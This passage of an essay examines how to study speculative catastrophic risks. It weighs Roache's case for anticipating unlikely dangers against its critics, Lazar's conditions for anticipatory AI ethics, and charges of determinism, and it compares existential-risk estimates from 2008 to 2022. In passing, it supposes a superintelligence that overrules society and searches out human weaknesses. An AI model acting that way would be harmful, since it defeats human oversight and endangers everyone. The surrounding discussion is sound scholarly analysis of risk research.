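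King, Whitaker and Jones's *Speculative Ethics* summarises a 2008 reply by the philosopher Rebecca Roache. She argued that we should think about possibilities before they are real, to find out which might bring great harm or great good, so that we can avoid the harm and pursue the good. Otherwise, society could spend years developing something and discover only at the end that it should not have. Roache did not want to exclude even very unlikely possibilities if enough was at stake, just as rescuers may search a cave for a lost child even when they will probably fail.

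King and colleagues changed the example to one in which several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search every cave at once. It would then be reasonable to start where the chance of success is greatest. They also argued that Roache's reasoning has no stopping point, since nobody can examine every imaginable future to find the ones worth examining. When she cited a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider as a case in which people took an unlikely danger seriously, they answered that this did not show the plaintiffs were right to do so.

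The two sides are closer than they seem. King and colleagues want ethicists to prioritise what is most important and most likely, which requires at least a rough estimate of likelihood. Roache accepted that some projects are too speculative to justify the resources. A sensible compromise is to begin with small studies and commit more resources only if the danger still seems plausible afterwards. Freitas's paper on gray goo was such a study, needing only one researcher to replace a vague fear with claims about heat and detection that others could criticise.

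Nordmann's complaint is most convincing when someone skips this step. He pointed out that a warning that the Netherlands will be under water if current warming continues leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and how they could change it. The warning alone does not lead them to draft an ethics for a drowned country. In 2000, the equivalent question about assemblers would have been whether anyone was close to building one, and nobody was.

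In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that MINT dates to May 2025, the philosopher of AI Seth Lazar has since suggested four conditions that make looking ahead worthwhile: the technology is advancing fast, a discovery could soon be in wide use, the outcome could be very good or very bad, and people have ways to influence it. He also advises ethicists to stay within a "technological horizon", the futures we can understand reasonably well from today's technology and institutions.

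Lazar's conditions would have separated the futurists' three technologies fairly well. In 2001 genetic engineering was advancing fast, as the mousepox experiment showed, and governments could still influence how researchers used it. Molecular assemblers were not advancing in the same way. But superintelligence would also have failed the conditions in 2002. A researcher who followed them strictly would have ignored AI until roughly when companies were already building very capable systems, and would have had less time to prepare. The conditions are therefore more useful for allocating most research effort than for ruling out topics entirely.

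### Fixed paths and borrowed values

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field's threat-based models and, more broadly, the idea that technology follows a path of its own, so that anything possible and useful will eventually be built unless research stops altogether. A researcher who believes this will look for ways to survive a dangerous technology and overlook the political choices that might prevent it. Cremer and Kemp also argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built its own transhumanist and utilitarian values into the study of risk.

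Lazar similarly charges much of the theory of existential risk from AI with determinism. He says it ignores the world into which people would release a superintelligence, as if the machine's properties alone settled the outcome. He compares this with forecasts that algorithms would trap everyone in political echo chambers, which turned out to be far too simple.

The researchers can partly answer the charge of determinism. Bostrom's differential technological development would be pointless if nobody could change when technologies arrive, and the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 plainly thought that governments could slow their research. Some of them may still believe that superintelligence is coming sooner or later, but that is a much weaker form of determinism. The researchers also assume only that society would have little influence over the effects of a machine powerful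 enough to overrule it, which is a claim about power that may be false.

Toby Ord had already answered the objection about values in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that people can have reason to prevent extinction out of concern for those now alive, out of duty to earlier generations, or because humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Accepting these reasons doesn't require wanting to become posthuman. But they justify studying extinction much better than they justify studying Bostrom's wider category of existential risk.

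Kent's work on the collider suggests a way to separate values from probabilities. He first set the acceptable risk at 10⁻¹⁵ per year, counting only people alive today. He then supposed that ten billion people might live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century, which comes to 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year. Readers can see how much concern for future people changes the limit, and anyone who rejects that concern can use the first figure.

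Cremer and Kemp's complaint about who decides is harder to answer. At Brookhaven, the physicists who wanted the knowledge, or colleagues close to them, also judged the danger to everyone else. More democratic procedures would not add expertise in nuclear physics, but physics cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. It would probably be best for specialists to estimate the probability, outsiders with no stake to check the estimate, and the public's representatives to decide whether the probability is low enough.

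### Would it be better to study weaknesses?

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that researchers had concentrated on dramatic hazards and neglected vulnerability and exposure. A civilisation may collapse without any single spectacular cause if its systems are fragile enough for ordinary shocks to spread. They called such collapses "boring apocalypses". That year, Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed classifying catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or contain it.

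The classification describes an engineered pathogen by the system that fails (the human body), how the failure spreads (contagion and travel), and how the response may fail (hospitals and health agencies act too late). A new natural disease fits almost the same description. This makes the classification useful for dangers with no record, since a government that improves ventilation and disease surveillance gains some protection from both natural and engineered diseases.

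The approach also requires less knowledge of probabilities. If a food reserve would halve the deaths in any disaster that darkens the sky, it would halve the expected deaths from such disasters whether they come once in a hundred years or once in a million. The government still needs the probability to decide how large a reserve is worth buying, and estimating it requires some knowledge of volcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war.

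Preparation would help little against some threats. If a strangelet began to consume the Earth, food reserves and spare power stations would be useless, so the only protection is to avoid creating one. A superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, could search for whatever weaknesses people had failed to repair. Threat maps therefore remain necessary in such cases. Studying vulnerability complements them, and it probably deserves the larger share of funding for disasters that many people could survive. It also partly corrects the etiological approach, which starts with each separate cause.

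### How the rankings have changed

Researchers have repeated Bostrom's exercise often enough to compare the results. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where Mangano also spoke. The median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

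| Cause | Oxford, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 19% | about 17% | 6% | 1% |
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | no separate figure | no separate question | no separate question |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because Ord's figures also include catastrophes that people would survive but never recover from. Even so, the order clearly changed. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth. By 2008 the two were level. By 2020 AI was well ahead, and Ord counted nanotechnology only within his entry for other human-made dangers, which he put at 2% in total.

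Concern about nanotechnology fell partly in response to evidence, since no assembler had appeared. But nobody had shown that an arms race between molecular factories would be less deadly than Bostrom feared. Fewer people were also studying the subject, so the lack of a separate question about it in 2022 partly reflects declining interest.

For AI, the first part of the rise came before the strongest evidence. No AI system brought superintelligence obviously closer between 2002 and 2008, and the change in that period may only show that an audience in Oxford disagreed with one philosopher. After about 2012, programs that learn from data improved very quickly, which was evidence that machines may come to exceed people.

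Estimates also stayed the same when the evidence changed. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% each time. Language models went from producing broken paragraphs to passing professional examinations over the same period. Perhaps the researchers thought the danger of powerful AI did not depend on how soon it came. Or perhaps many people write 5% when they think something is unlikely but do not want to dismiss it.

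The tournament gives the clearest view of opinion because its participants could all read the same arguments. The specialists still put the probability of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The two groups had the same facts about AI but differed in how readily they would believe that something unprecedented was going to happen.

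Time will not settle the dispute quickly either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, that outcome will favour a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 1% chance over one who gave it 19%, but only by a factor of about 1.2 (99% divided by 81%).

Short-range forecasts can be scored. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's forecasts for the first few years and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and the specialists about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress. The review did not show who was right about extinction, because the people who feared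 AI most had been about as accurate on the short-range questions as those who feared it least.
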